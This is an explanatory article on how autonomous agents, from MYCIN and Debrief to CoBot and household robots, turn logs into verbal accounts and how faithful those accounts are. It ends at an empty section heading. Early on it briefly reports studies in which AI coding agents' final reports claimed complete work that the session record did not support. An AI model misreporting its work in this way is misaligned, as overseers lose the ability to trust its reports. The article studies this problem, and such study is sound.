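# How autonomous agents describe their experience and explain their decisions in words

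## What it means for an agent to put its experience into words

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples are a robot that carries parcels through an office building, a program that plays a video game, a self-driving car, and a language model that edits software. Many agents can also produce text about what they have done. People rely on that text because they seldom watch the agent work, but it can read well and still be wrong.

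An *account* is any text in which an agent, or a system attached to it, describes what the agent did or explains why. *Verbalisation* is the conversion of an agent's recorded experience into language, a sense the word took on in robotics in 2016. An agent's *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, by which it picks an action in each situation. The surrounding software usually keeps an *execution log*, a record of actions and observations that the agent does not write itself.

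An account can convey what happened, why the agent acted as it did, and whether it succeeded. In practice, it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether language models can build other agents to order, nine of the builders' final reports lacked support in the record, and in all nine the builder claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, the builder admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them.

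### A robot that arrives late

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a mailroom at 14:00 with a parcel for room 412. The trip normally takes six minutes. This time the log reads:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Left mailroom |
| 14:01 | Reached lift; lift not available |
| 14:07 | Entered lift |
| 14:09 | Left lift on floor 4; obstacle across east corridor; new route through west corridor |
| 14:15 | Reached room 412; opened compartment |

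The wait cost six minutes and the detour three. The recipient asks what took so long, and the robot might produce any of these replies:

- "I waited six minutes for the lift. Then something was blocking the east corridor, so I went round by the west side, which added three minutes."
- "I left the mailroom at 14:00, took the lift to the fourth floor, drove along the west corridor and reached room 412 at 14:15."
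- "There were a lot of people in the corridors after a meeting, and I slowed down to keep them safe."

The reply about the lift and the obstacle is true and gives the causes of the delay. The bare itinerary is also true, but the recipient learns nothing about the delay from it. The story about the crowd has no basis in the log, yet most people would believe it because robots do slow down near people. None of the replies establishes whether the recipient got the parcel. The log ends with an open compartment, so "I delivered your parcel" would claim more than the evidence supports.

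Researchers use the word *faithful* for two different properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's decision. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) applies the word to reports whose claims are supported by the record of the session. The itinerary is faithful in this second sense because the log supports its claims. The first sense doesn't apply because the itinerary gives no reasons.

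An account can also match the log and still give the wrong reason. Suppose the robot changed route because of a software rule that sends it through the west corridor after 14:05, not because of the obstacle. The log would be the same, and the reply about the obstacle would still match it, but the causal claim made with the word "so" would be false.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. The crowd story is plausible and unfaithful in both senses. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

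Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

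They think strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation simplifies the reasoning it describes and so is bound to differ from it somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Where the words come from

An agent's most direct source for describing its experience is its execution log. A program can fill sentence templates from the log, or a language model can turn it into prose. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) reviews robot systems that work from task histories, symbolic plans and behaviour trees (diagrams that break a goal into sub-goals and actions). Systems that rely on such formal records produce mostly true statements, but the statements are verbose and only the robot's designers can read them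 easily. Language models write better prose but risk *hallucination*, a statement in generated text that its source material does not support. If the log does not record why a robot changed its route, rewriting the log in better prose will not add the reason.

A second system can instead work from observed behaviour. It collects many situations and the agent's action in each, then fits a simpler description, such as "goes west when something blocks the east corridor". This is attractive when the policy is a neural network with no readable rules. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind this approach, that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. The robot with the 14:05 rule shows how that assumption can fail. An observer who saw it only on afternoons with an obstacle in the corridor could not tell the two policies apart.

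Developers can also collect explanations that people give for actions and train a generator to write similar ones, as they have done for a game-playing agent. The generator produces a *rationale*, which justifies an action as a human might, without claiming to show how the agent chose it. A rationale is usually *post hoc*, meaning that it is produced after the decision, by a process that may have played no part in it. Rationales tend to be plausible, since the generator learned from human explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that this method does not guarantee faithfulness.

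One source specific to language-model agents is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. The model then produces the answer or action with that text as part of its input, so the text can influence the result. Finding out whether it did in a particular case requires an experiment.

### How to check an account

The simplest way to check an account is to break it into separate claims and look for each one in the log. This can measure omissions as well as falsehoods. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 real working sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. This suggests how much the reader has to take on trust, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since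 a summary ought to leave things out. Checking against the log also reveals little about an agent's reasons, as the 14:05 rule showed.

An *intervention test* checks whether a stated reason affected an action. The tester changes the reason, or the evidence it cites, and sees whether the action changes. For the robot, an engineer could rerun the trip in simulation with the east corridor clear. If the robot still goes west, the obstacle did not decide the route. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an equivalent test, called erasure, for models that classify text. Deleting the words that the explanation marks as most relevant should change the decision, while deleting the least relevant words should not. But if the obstacle and the 14:05 rule would each have sent the robot west, removing either one leaves the route unchanged, and a tester who removes one at a time will wrongly dismiss both.

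The remaining option is to compare the account with the agent's internal computation. If a robot runs on written rules, an engineer can look up which rule fired. A neural network has only numerical activations, and researchers have to find out by experiment what these contribute to its output. One technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses it to score language models' explanations for faithfulness, and has another model, GPT-4o, rate the same explanations for plausibility. The two scores rose together on both datasets. This gives no reason to distrust an explanation for being convincing, though the paper urges caution because the sample was small.

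### MYCIN: explanations read off the rules

People wanted such accounts from programs long before language models existed. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infectious diseases. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, with a number for the strength of each conclusion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the code of the rule behind MYCIN's current question. The group realised that translating the rule into English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

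MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both drew on what Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the history tree. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions and rules MYCIN had tried to reach it and whether each rule had succeeded. In their sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The screen shows that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the facts already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, then gives the rule that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one goal up the tree, to the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. For the staining result, the reply is that the physician had supplied it in answer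 to question 11.

The program could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified streptococcus and displayed the clause that failed. The rule required a spherical organism, and this one was rod-shaped.

These explanations were nearly faithful by construction, because MYCIN displayed the actual rule it was using. However, the explanation routines did not read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that decided which rules to try and when. Programmers had written their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines, so explanations of its behavior were accurate only as long as that understanding was correct.

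The project's members came to see a different weakness as more serious, which was that MYCIN could display a rule but contained no information about why the rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. Students, unlike physicians who already knew the medicine, could not fill in that reasoning themselves.

### Debrief: replaying the decision

In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) thought paraphrased rules made poor explanations because they gave too much detail about the program and too little about the subject. His system, Debrief, worked with a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. After a mission, a user could select a line in the summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reason.

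Debrief first reconstructed the situation behind the pilot program's decision. It reran the decision, disconnected from the flight simulator, to confirm that the same action resulted. Then it removed features of the situation one at a time, rerunning the decision each time. If the action changed, the missing feature had mattered, and Debrief included it in the explanation. The weapons decision took seven reruns. Two established that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it mattered, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The reruns also showed that the pilot program would have flown closer in slightly different circumstances.

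Debrief used an intervention test to write its explanations, so the reasons it gave had already passed a check against the policy that made the decision. This is not true of most later systems. Johnson pointed out that Debrief could miss a reason when that reason was the absence of something, unless the programmers had given "unknown" an explicit value.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried the system during its development. Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for judging the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it, but he gives no scores. The pilots kept wanting to question the beliefs mentioned in the explanations, so Johnson added a question type for this.

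### People as a standard of comparison

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people asked "why did you do that?" often don't do what Debrief did, or even consult a record. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

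In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever cited the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused their behaviour tend to consult general theories about what would plausibly cause it. Their reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. This is supported by a study in which including or cutting certain descriptions in a passage from a novel made no detectable difference to its emotional impact. Readers who saw the descriptions believed that they had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same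 effect, so the experience of reading them seems to have added nothing to the explanation.

The two psychologists acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but people still make mistakes about causes, and causes are what someone wants to know about when asking an agent why it acted. A system trained on human explanations could therefore imitate them perfectly and still have learned, in part, from people's mistaken theories about themselves.

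## A service robot that describes its route

In the 2010s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh ran four service robots called CoBots, short for Collaborative Robots. A CoBot carries objects between offices, delivers messages and escorts visitors. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) report in *CoBots* that the four had driven themselves more than 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings in three years. A CoBot has a basket but no hands, so it asks people nearby for help with tasks like pressing lift buttons.

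The robots kept detailed logs, but only their developers could understand them. In *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, a talk on the project, Veloso (2017) listed questions that someone might ask a CoBot, including "Which path did you take?" and "Why are you late?" Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) wanted the robot to reply in plain English, and their paper, *Verbalization*, gave the term "verbalisation" its meaning in robotics. Their system can answer the question about the path but not the one about lateness.

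### The map and the route plan

A CoBot's map is a set of points joined by edges. Each point has the form (x, y, b, z), where x and y give the position, b the building and z the floor. Each edge has the form (p₁, p₂, d, t), where p₁ and p₂ are the points it joins, d is the distance between them and t is the time needed to cover it. The researchers then added labels that people would recognise: room numbers, room types such as office or kitchen, and lists of the points in each corridor or bridge.

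A route plan consists of a starting point, a finishing point, an ordered list of waypoints and the straight edges that connect them. The robot turns only at waypoints. A simple program could read such a plan aloud, and the paper gives an example that begins "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This description is accurate but suits few listeners. A developer looking for a fault may want exact coordinates, while someone in an office may want room numbers, and perhaps only for the part of the trip near their door.

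### Three settings for the same journey

Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined a *verbalisation space*, the set of different ways to tell one route. It has three settings:

- **Abstraction** is the vocabulary. Level 1 uses the map's raw coordinates. Level 2 uses distances, angles and times. Level 3 uses left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4 uses the names of rooms, corridors and bridges.
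- **Locality** is the part of the route to describe: all of it, one region such as a floor, or the surroundings of one landmark.
- **Specificity** is the amount of detail: a general picture, a summary for each floor, or a detailed narrative that covers every edge.

The table shows what an account of the whole route contains for each combination of abstraction and specificity. It follows the version in Selvaraj's master's thesis, *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (2017).

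| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | Start and finish points | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmark |
| Summary | Start and finish points on each floor | Distance and time on each floor | Distance and angles on each floor | First and last landmark on each floor |
| Detailed narrative | Start and finish points, and time for each edge | Angle of each turn, and distance and time for each edge | Direction of each turn, and distance for each edge | Every landmark on the route |

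With four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity, there are 36 ways to tell any route.

### From Office 3201 to Office 7416

The paper's main example is a trip from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh. The listener is a researcher who wants landmarks, the whole route and full detail. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. It reads the three settings.
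2. It chooses the vocabulary for the abstraction level, in this case the names of rooms, corridors and bridges.
3. It labels the points on the route with names from the map.
4. It keeps only the part of the route that the locality setting calls for. Here it keeps everything.
5. It divides the route into segments, one per sentence. Points with the same label merge, which leaves seven segments.
6. It fills in a sentence template for each segment.
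7. It joins the sentences with the word "then".

The researchers wrote the templates by hand. The one for corridors and bridges consists of "I", either "went through" or "took", and a blank for the name. The program picks the verb at random to avoid repetition and copies the name from the labelled route.

| Segment | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Office 3201 | "I started from Office 3201" |
| Corridor 3200 | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
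| Lift | "I took the elevator to the seventh floor" |
| Seventh-floor bridge | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| Seventh-floor kitchen | "I passed the kitchen" |
| Corridor 7400 | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| Office 7416 | "I reached Office 7416" |

Suppose the listener walked with the robot and only wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor. The settings become level 2, seventh-floor region and general picture. Step 4 drops the third floor, step 5 merges what remains into one segment, and the result is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

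Even the detailed version leaves out parts of the trip. The robot turned left at the kitchen, but the level 4 templates have no words for turns. It would also have needed someone to press the lift buttons, and no template covers asking for help. A person describing the same trip would probably mention the stranger at the lift before the corridor number.

### What the word counts measured

To evaluate the algorithm, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 24 random routes in one building, half of them on a single floor. They described each route in all 36 ways, which gave 864 texts, and counted the words and numbers in them. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the level of abstraction, summaries between 14 and 21, and general pictures between 10 and 18. Summaries were barely longer than general pictures because a summary has one phrase per floor, so the two are identical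 on a single-floor route. Most level 4 texts contained no numbers, except for the detailed narratives, which included office numbers. Narrowing the locality made the texts shorter.

The authors concluded that they had succeeded in varying the narratives, and the counts support that. They tested only whether the program could produce varied accounts, because they considered the need for them already well documented. But a program that reported the wrong corridor every time would have scored just as well. The counts also don't measure whether a listener would understand the robot better, or whether an office worker would prefer the account intended for office workers.

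*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) used a different design to test what a listener learns. Participants saw a picture of a robot's surroundings and part of its plan in words, with one more action added at each step. They weren't told the robot's goal, and after each step they picked it from three possibilities or said that they didn't know. A text that helps people guess correctly after two actions is more informative than one that takes five, whatever its length.

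### A plan told in the past tense

The 864 texts are also limited because the researchers ran the algorithm on route plans, so no robot had to make the trips. They present verbalisation as a way to summarise what robots experience, but they also write that a route account can cover either a planned route or a travelled one, and that they "do not distinguish between the future and past tenses". They count this as a strength because the same method can produce both driving directions and a travel diary.

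That works as long as the trip goes to plan, but people are most likely to ask questions when it doesn't. The CoBots did change their plans. If one robot found a hallway blocked, it alerted the others, and the scheduling software sent them another way. The delivery robot from the introduction met an obstacle in the east corridor and went round by the west. The algorithm would falsely report "I went through the east corridor" if it received the original plan, and would name the right corridor but omit the detour if it received the revised one. The description could also leave out the six-minute wait for the lift, because level 2 may use either expected or actual times. The paper doesn't specify whether the 75 seconds in its own example were expected or actual.

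In principle this is easy to fix, because the algorithm needs only a list of points and could use recorded positions instead of planned ones. Selvaraj writes that it can work from log files and live data, but the evaluation in his thesis again uses twelve multi-floor and twelve single-floor routes and compares how the text varies. The 2016 system is therefore best described as a good way to put a route into words. Its description matches the route the robot took only if the input does, and neither evaluation tested whether it did.

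### Requests in ordinary language

Visitors to the building could not be expected to know about abstraction levels, so Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, wanted people to be able to ask in their own words for an account, and then for a different one. Someone who heard the long version might reply, "Shorter, please, and just the eighth floor", which would change both specificity and locality.

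To learn how people phrase such requests, the researchers ran an online study with 100 participants. They told each participant what kind of information to request, showed the robot's reply, and asked for a second request that would change the reply. They trained a model on these requests to map each one to a position in the verbalisation space. The model's accuracy rose as they added data from more participants, which the researchers took as a sign that people's varied wording comes down to a manageable set of keywords. They then built the model into a dialogue system for CoBot.

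Accuracy in this study refers to how well the robot understands requests. A robot can correctly understand that someone wants a short account of the eighth floor and still give them a false one.

### Answers computed from the log

Later work on CoBot did start from the record of what happened. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, treated the robot's log as its memory. The log stores every message the robot's software modules exchange, across more than 50 channels. They used two channels, one that records the task in progress and one that records the robot's position, from which they could reconstruct its path, distance and travel time.

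Their program turns a question into a search of the log. For "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?", it selects the book deliveries and returns the largest distance. Other operations return the smallest value, the average or the total. The same researchers had earlier added operations that count matching records, list them or check that at least one exists.

For the evaluation, 20 people wrote 140 questions about time and distance. The researchers discarded seven that were ungrammatical or did not fit any operation. They repeatedly trained the program that labels the parts of a question on 19 people's questions and tested it on the remaining person's. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean it found every relevant part and mislabelled nothing. In a separate test, the robot started without meanings for phrases such as "farthest" and asked the user whenever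 it was stuck. By the end, it interpreted about five in seven questions correctly without asking for help.

These figures again measure how well the robot understood the questions. For the answers, Perera and Veloso proposed "checkable answers", which show the computation behind the result. If the robot has taken "delivering a book" to mean any delivery, a user can catch the error by looking at the computation, but not from the number alone.

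The log also records whether the robot's current path is blocked and what questions it has asked people, which is much of the information needed to explain a delay. But the 2018 program was built for questions about time and distance, and doesn't connect a blocked path to a late arrival.

### A humanoid in the kitchen

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended verbalisation from driving to handling objects. The robot, ARMAR-III, has two arms with five-fingered hands and operates in a kitchen at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. As it works, a program logs the steps of its plan, the movements of its base and hands, and each grasp and release. When a user asks about a particular time or object, the system selects the matching entries, looks up nearby landmarks and fills in templates. Later household robots use language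 models to search such records.

Instead of locality, the kitchen system has a setting for the kind of event to report, which can be the task, the steps of the plan, or the individual movements. An account of plan steps reads fairly naturally, as in "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand", followed by a time of four seconds. The accounts of individual movements are much harder to read. One sentence begins "I moved my right hand from tableCenter to tableCorner1" and gives the distance as 44.345375 mm.

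That sentence can't be true. On the paper's map, the centre and the corner of the table are about 800 mm apart, so a hand that moved 44 mm did not travel from one to the other. At this setting, the system names the landmarks nearest to the start and end of a movement. The hand probably crossed the halfway line between the two, which was enough to change the label. The coordinates in the log may have been correct, and the error came in when the program replaced them with names.

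The log can also be wrong before the system puts it into words. The system records a grasp if the robot's fingers are closing and their curvature changes by more than a threshold. A hand that closed beside the cereal box might meet the same condition, and the robot would then report that it had grasped the cereal.

Zhu and colleagues could not have discovered this in their evaluation, because they ran it in a simulator chosen so that actions would not fail. Yet they open their paper by observing that people want to know what happened when a task goes wrong. They report that the narratives matched the requested settings and became more human-like at higher levels of abstraction, but they give no scores or user ratings.

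### Why templates rarely invent things and cannot give reasons

A template system has an advantage over a language model because every name and number in its output comes from the map, the route or the log, and a person wrote all the other words in advance. CoBot could not have attributed a delay to a crowd in the corridor, because it had no template that mentioned crowds. When an account is wrong, an engineer can trace the mistake to an entry, label or template and correct it for every future account.

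The fixed wording still needs care. The CoBot template for rooms randomly uses either "visited" or "passed", which the researchers treated as synonyms. A robot that drove past the kitchen could therefore report that it had visited it, which might confuse a person waiting for a parcel.

Templates also depend on labels that someone has to write. Selvaraj considered writing them by hand impractical for large or changing buildings, so he trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor CoBot had reached by lift. The network made no mistakes on a newly collected test set. Automatic labelling saves work, but it can also introduce perception errors into the robot's description. If the network mistook the fifth floor for the sixth, the template would still produce a clear sentence, but it would name the wrong floor.

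Explaining a route is harder than describing it. For Selvaraj, "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation. It is easy to write a template that includes "because", but the robot needs a reason to put after it. MYCIN could display the rule behind its question because that rule was stored. A route plan contains only the chosen route, not the routes the planner rejected or its reasons for rejecting them. To explain a detour truthfully, CoBot's planner would have to record those alternatives, or the robot would have to rerun the decision without the obstacle, as Debrief did for its simulated pilot.

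Selvaraj's explanations concern the floor-recognition network. His method finds the regions of an image that matter most to the network's answer, and a second network names the objects in them. In his example, a robot places itself near Room 5 "because" it sees a chair and a pot in certain parts of the image. This is more than a description, since the regions come from an analysis of the network that made the decision. But the second network supplies the names, so the explanation would mention the chair even if the floor network had responded to the carpet under it.

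## Household robots that answer questions about their past

CoBot used templates to describe one trip at a time, and the kitchen robot in Karlsruhe narrated a single short task. The owner of a household robot might instead ask "Where did you put my keys?" or "What did you do last Tuesday?" after the robot has collected months of camera images, joint positions, speech and task data. Nobody can write a template for every kind of event in that record, and it is too long to give to a language model all at once.

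In *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts up to two million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. They still had to leave out every second camera image to fit their longer histories. Language models also have trouble using everything in a very long input, and the computation required grows with the square of the input's length.

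Their solution depends on *episodic memory*, a term from the study of human memory. For a robot, it means a stored record of what the robot perceived, did and heard at particular times, organised so that a program can find individual events later. It starts from the execution log but adds summaries. A language model writes many of these, so part of the memory is already an account of what happened and may contain mistakes.

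### A tree of memories

The 2024 system, H-EMV, arranges the memory as a tree. Each node covers a stretch of time, and the nodes below it cover parts of that stretch.

| Level | What a node contains | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Images, sound, joint positions, speech, and the current action and goal at one moment | Sensors and control software |
| 1 | The objects in view and their spatial relations, such as "on top" or "inside" | Object detection and fixed rules |
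| 2 | An event: moments with the same scene and action | Templates |
| 3 | A goal: the events that served it | Templates |
| 4 and up | A summary of several goals, then of longer and longer periods | A language model |

To build the upper levels, a program gives the language model a chronological list of nodes. The model groups neighbouring nodes that belong together and writes a summary of each group. The summaries become the next list, and this repeats until a single node covers the robot's whole history. If the model skips an item or puts it in two groups, the program returns an error message and prompts the model again.

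### Following one question down the tree

When someone asks ARMAR-7, the newest humanoid in the Karlsruhe family, a question such as "What colour was the cup you brought me yesterday?", a language model handles it. The model is first given only the top node's dates and summary, but it can write short commands to open, close or search inside a node.

1. The model opens the top node and finds the branch for yesterday.
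2. It searches that branch for entries similar in meaning to "bringing a cup".
3. It closes the branches that look irrelevant, which keeps its input short.
4. It opens the matching branch down to the moment when the robot held the cup. The summaries mention a cup but not its colour.
5. It sends the camera image from that moment to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and asks about the colour.
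6. It passes the result to the function that replies to the user.

The question is invented, but Bärmann and colleagues illustrate their system with the same sequence of steps. A template could not have supplied the colour, because nobody had put it into words before the question was asked. The commands also leave a trace, which an engineer can read to see whether the model opened the branch for the wrong day.

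### How often the answers were right

The evaluation of CoBot's route descriptions counted words. Bärmann and colleagues instead compared answers with known correct ones, using three kinds of data:

- **Simulated housework.** They took recordings of people carrying out instructions in a simulated home and treated those people as the robot. The recordings last about six minutes on average. The researchers strung together up to 100 of them with made-up dates, so that the longest histories span nearly two months. A program generated 100 questions for each of five history lengths.
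- **Human video.** They wrote 40 questions about footage from cameras that people wore, including one video of almost seven hours.
- **A real robot.** They wrote 30 questions about 3.3 hours of ARMAR-7's activity, recorded over two months.

People graded the answers for the human video and the real robot. GPT-4o graded the answers for the simulations, and its grades matched a person's in 88% of 200 test cases.

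One baseline, labeled "one pass" in the table, gives Gemini the whole history as text in a single request. ReMEmbR, a baseline from other researchers, searches separate memories and has no summaries of longer periods. The simulation results are for the condition in which every system received correct information about objects and actions.

| Test | Method | Fully correct | At least partly correct | Input tokens |
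|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 50 recordings | One pass | 24% | 56% | 1,055,000 |
| | ReMEmbR | 7% | 22% | 12,600 |
| | H-EMV | 37% | 68% | 10,200 |
| Simulated, 100 recordings | One pass | Did not fit | Did not fit | – |
| | ReMEmbR | 5% | 18% | 12,700 |
| | H-EMV | 34% | 62% | 10,400 |
| Human video | One pass | 5% | 13% | 438,000 |
| | H-EMV with Gemini | 30% | 40% | 14,400 |
| ARMAR-7 | One pass | 43% | 53% | 227,000 |
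| | H-EMV with Gemini | 33% | 73% | 10,500 |
| | H-EMV with GPT-4o | 43% | 70% | 12,800 |

H-EMV consistently saves a large number of tokens, but its gain in accuracy is less certain, especially on the real robot. There, H-EMV with GPT-4o and the one-pass baseline each answered 13 of the 30 questions fully correctly. H-EMV was at least partly right on 21, compared with 16 for the baseline.

The comparison with ReMEmbR also depends on the questions. Many of the simulated ones ask about whole tasks, and ReMEmbR tends to retrieve single actions, such as picking up a mug, when the right answer is that the robot made breakfast. H-EMV answered only 32% of the descriptive questions correctly when Bärmann and colleagues tested it on the ReMEmbR project's dataset, which asks about very specific details.

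### Errors of perception, search and wording

A robot can answer wrongly because it misperceived something. In the shortest simulated histories, H-EMV answered 48% of questions fully correctly when it received the simulator's own record of objects and actions, but 28% when it received only images and speech. Its action recogniser was right 62% of the time, and its mistakes became part of the tree. Giving Gemini the images directly worked better on these short histories, at 57%, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 recordings.

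Even with perfect perception, about half the answers were not fully correct, and many of the remaining errors involved the search. The researchers read the traces behind the 20 ARMAR-7 answers from H-EMV with Gemini that were wrong or only partly right, and found that search problems contributed to 19 of them. In one case, the model opened a node in which the robot grasped the milk, but the robot had grasped it again later. An answer based on that node would describe a real event, so someone who checked its details against the log could find them all there and still miss that the question was about a different occasion.

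Poor construction of the tree contributed to seven of the 20 faulty answers. Some summaries, such as "performed various actions", were too vague for a search to match. Construction was a bigger problem with the human video, where every entry came from images, and contributed to 13 of 28 faulty answers.

Even if the system finds the right entries, a language model can misstate them. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tried to limit this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. They tested it on an industrial arm that helps a person inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. They recorded 18 runs and stored each run's duration, number of inspections, and "cost", meaning how often the robot was unsure and left a case to the person.

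Logical rules then compare the runs and label a run "typical" if each of its three values falls in the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs. A program combines these facts into a narrative, and a language model rewrites it to be simpler and shorter. At the highest level of detail, the average narrative shrank from 1,789 words to 132, and its score on a standard readability test rose from 48 to 85.

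The effect on errors is harder to judge because none of the three metrics counts false statements. The language model starts from facts that follow logically from the stored data, so it has less need to guess, but it can still get those facts wrong when it rewrites them. The researchers measured length, readability and the overlap in vocabulary between the two versions. The overlap averaged 0.79 at the highest level of detail, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores word order, so a rewrite that changed "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" to "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would get a perfect score.

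A faithful rewrite can also mislead. A factory worker who reads that one plan is "cheaper" would probably think of money, but here the word means that the robot's uncertainty was lower.

### Learning what to forget

H-EMV's tree grows for as long as the robot runs. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) added a way to delete old memories. The new version also updates the tree as events happen, whereas H-EMV built it afterwards from a complete recording.

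Every node gets an expiry time:

τ = t_end + Δt · γ

Here t_end is the time the node's events ended, and Δt is the default lifetime for the node's level, for example 15 minutes for raw observations or a day for goals. The factor γ is 1 up to the level of goals and doubles with each level above that, so broad summaries last longer than details.

Once a node has expired, a language model reads it and a list of rules about what matters to the user, then returns a relevance score α. The program moves the expiry time from τ to τ + α · Δt and deletes the node's contents if the new time has also passed. If Δt is one day, a goal that ended at noon on Monday and expired at noon on Tuesday is deleted if it scores 0 and kept until noon on Friday if it scores 3. The model can also keep a node forever. A deleted node leaves a placeholder with its dates, so the robot can tell that it has forgotten something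 from that period.

The rules for what to remember come from users. During a trial on the robot ARMAR-7, a user asked which people it had ever met. The robot could only answer "at least one human", and the user replied that this would have been important to remember. Later, the robot could report that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on the afternoon of 23 December 2025.

To test the method, the researchers asked the system about an event after its details had expired, told it to remember such things in future, and asked again after a similar event. The table shows the results for short simulated histories, with the 2024 method for comparison.

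| | With forgetting | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, first round | 20% | 58% |
| Fully correct, second round | 34% | 44% |
| Fully correct, both rounds | 27% | 51% |
| Nodes in the final tree, from goals upward | 52 | 95 |
| Input tokens per question | 9,400 | 14,600 |

*Learning to Forget* reports in its abstract that the system maintains its accuracy while using 45% less memory and 35% less computation at question time, and that accuracy rises by 70% in the second round. All three percentages follow from this table, but so does a fall in overall accuracy from 51% to 27%. The first-round score is low partly because the researchers timed those questions to come after the details were gone. The second round is a fairer comparison, and accuracy was still ten percentage points lower with forgetting.

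The claim about accuracy holds up better against a version that also updates its tree continuously but never forgets. That version scored 28% in the second round. It used about 9,100 tokens per question, so compared with this baseline, forgetting saves memory but no computation at question time. Forgetting also uses about 153,000 tokens per history to compute the relevance scores, although the robot can do this at night.

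On ARMAR-7's recordings, the forgetting system answered 20% of second-round questions fully correctly, compared with 44% for the 2024 method. If partly correct answers also count, the gap narrows to 48% against 52%.

Feedback often failed to save the right details. In the short simulated histories, the low-level details needed for 64% of the second-round questions were already gone when the questions were asked. Summaries also lose details. On longer simulated histories, a plain list of goals that the model could open and search, with no higher summaries and no forgetting, led to fully correct answers 71% of the time, compared with 32% for the 2024 tree and 17% for the forgetting system. The list needed 37,000 tokens per question, more than three times as many as the forgetting system, and this number would keep rising as the robot's history grew.

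### From "what happened" to "what went wrong"

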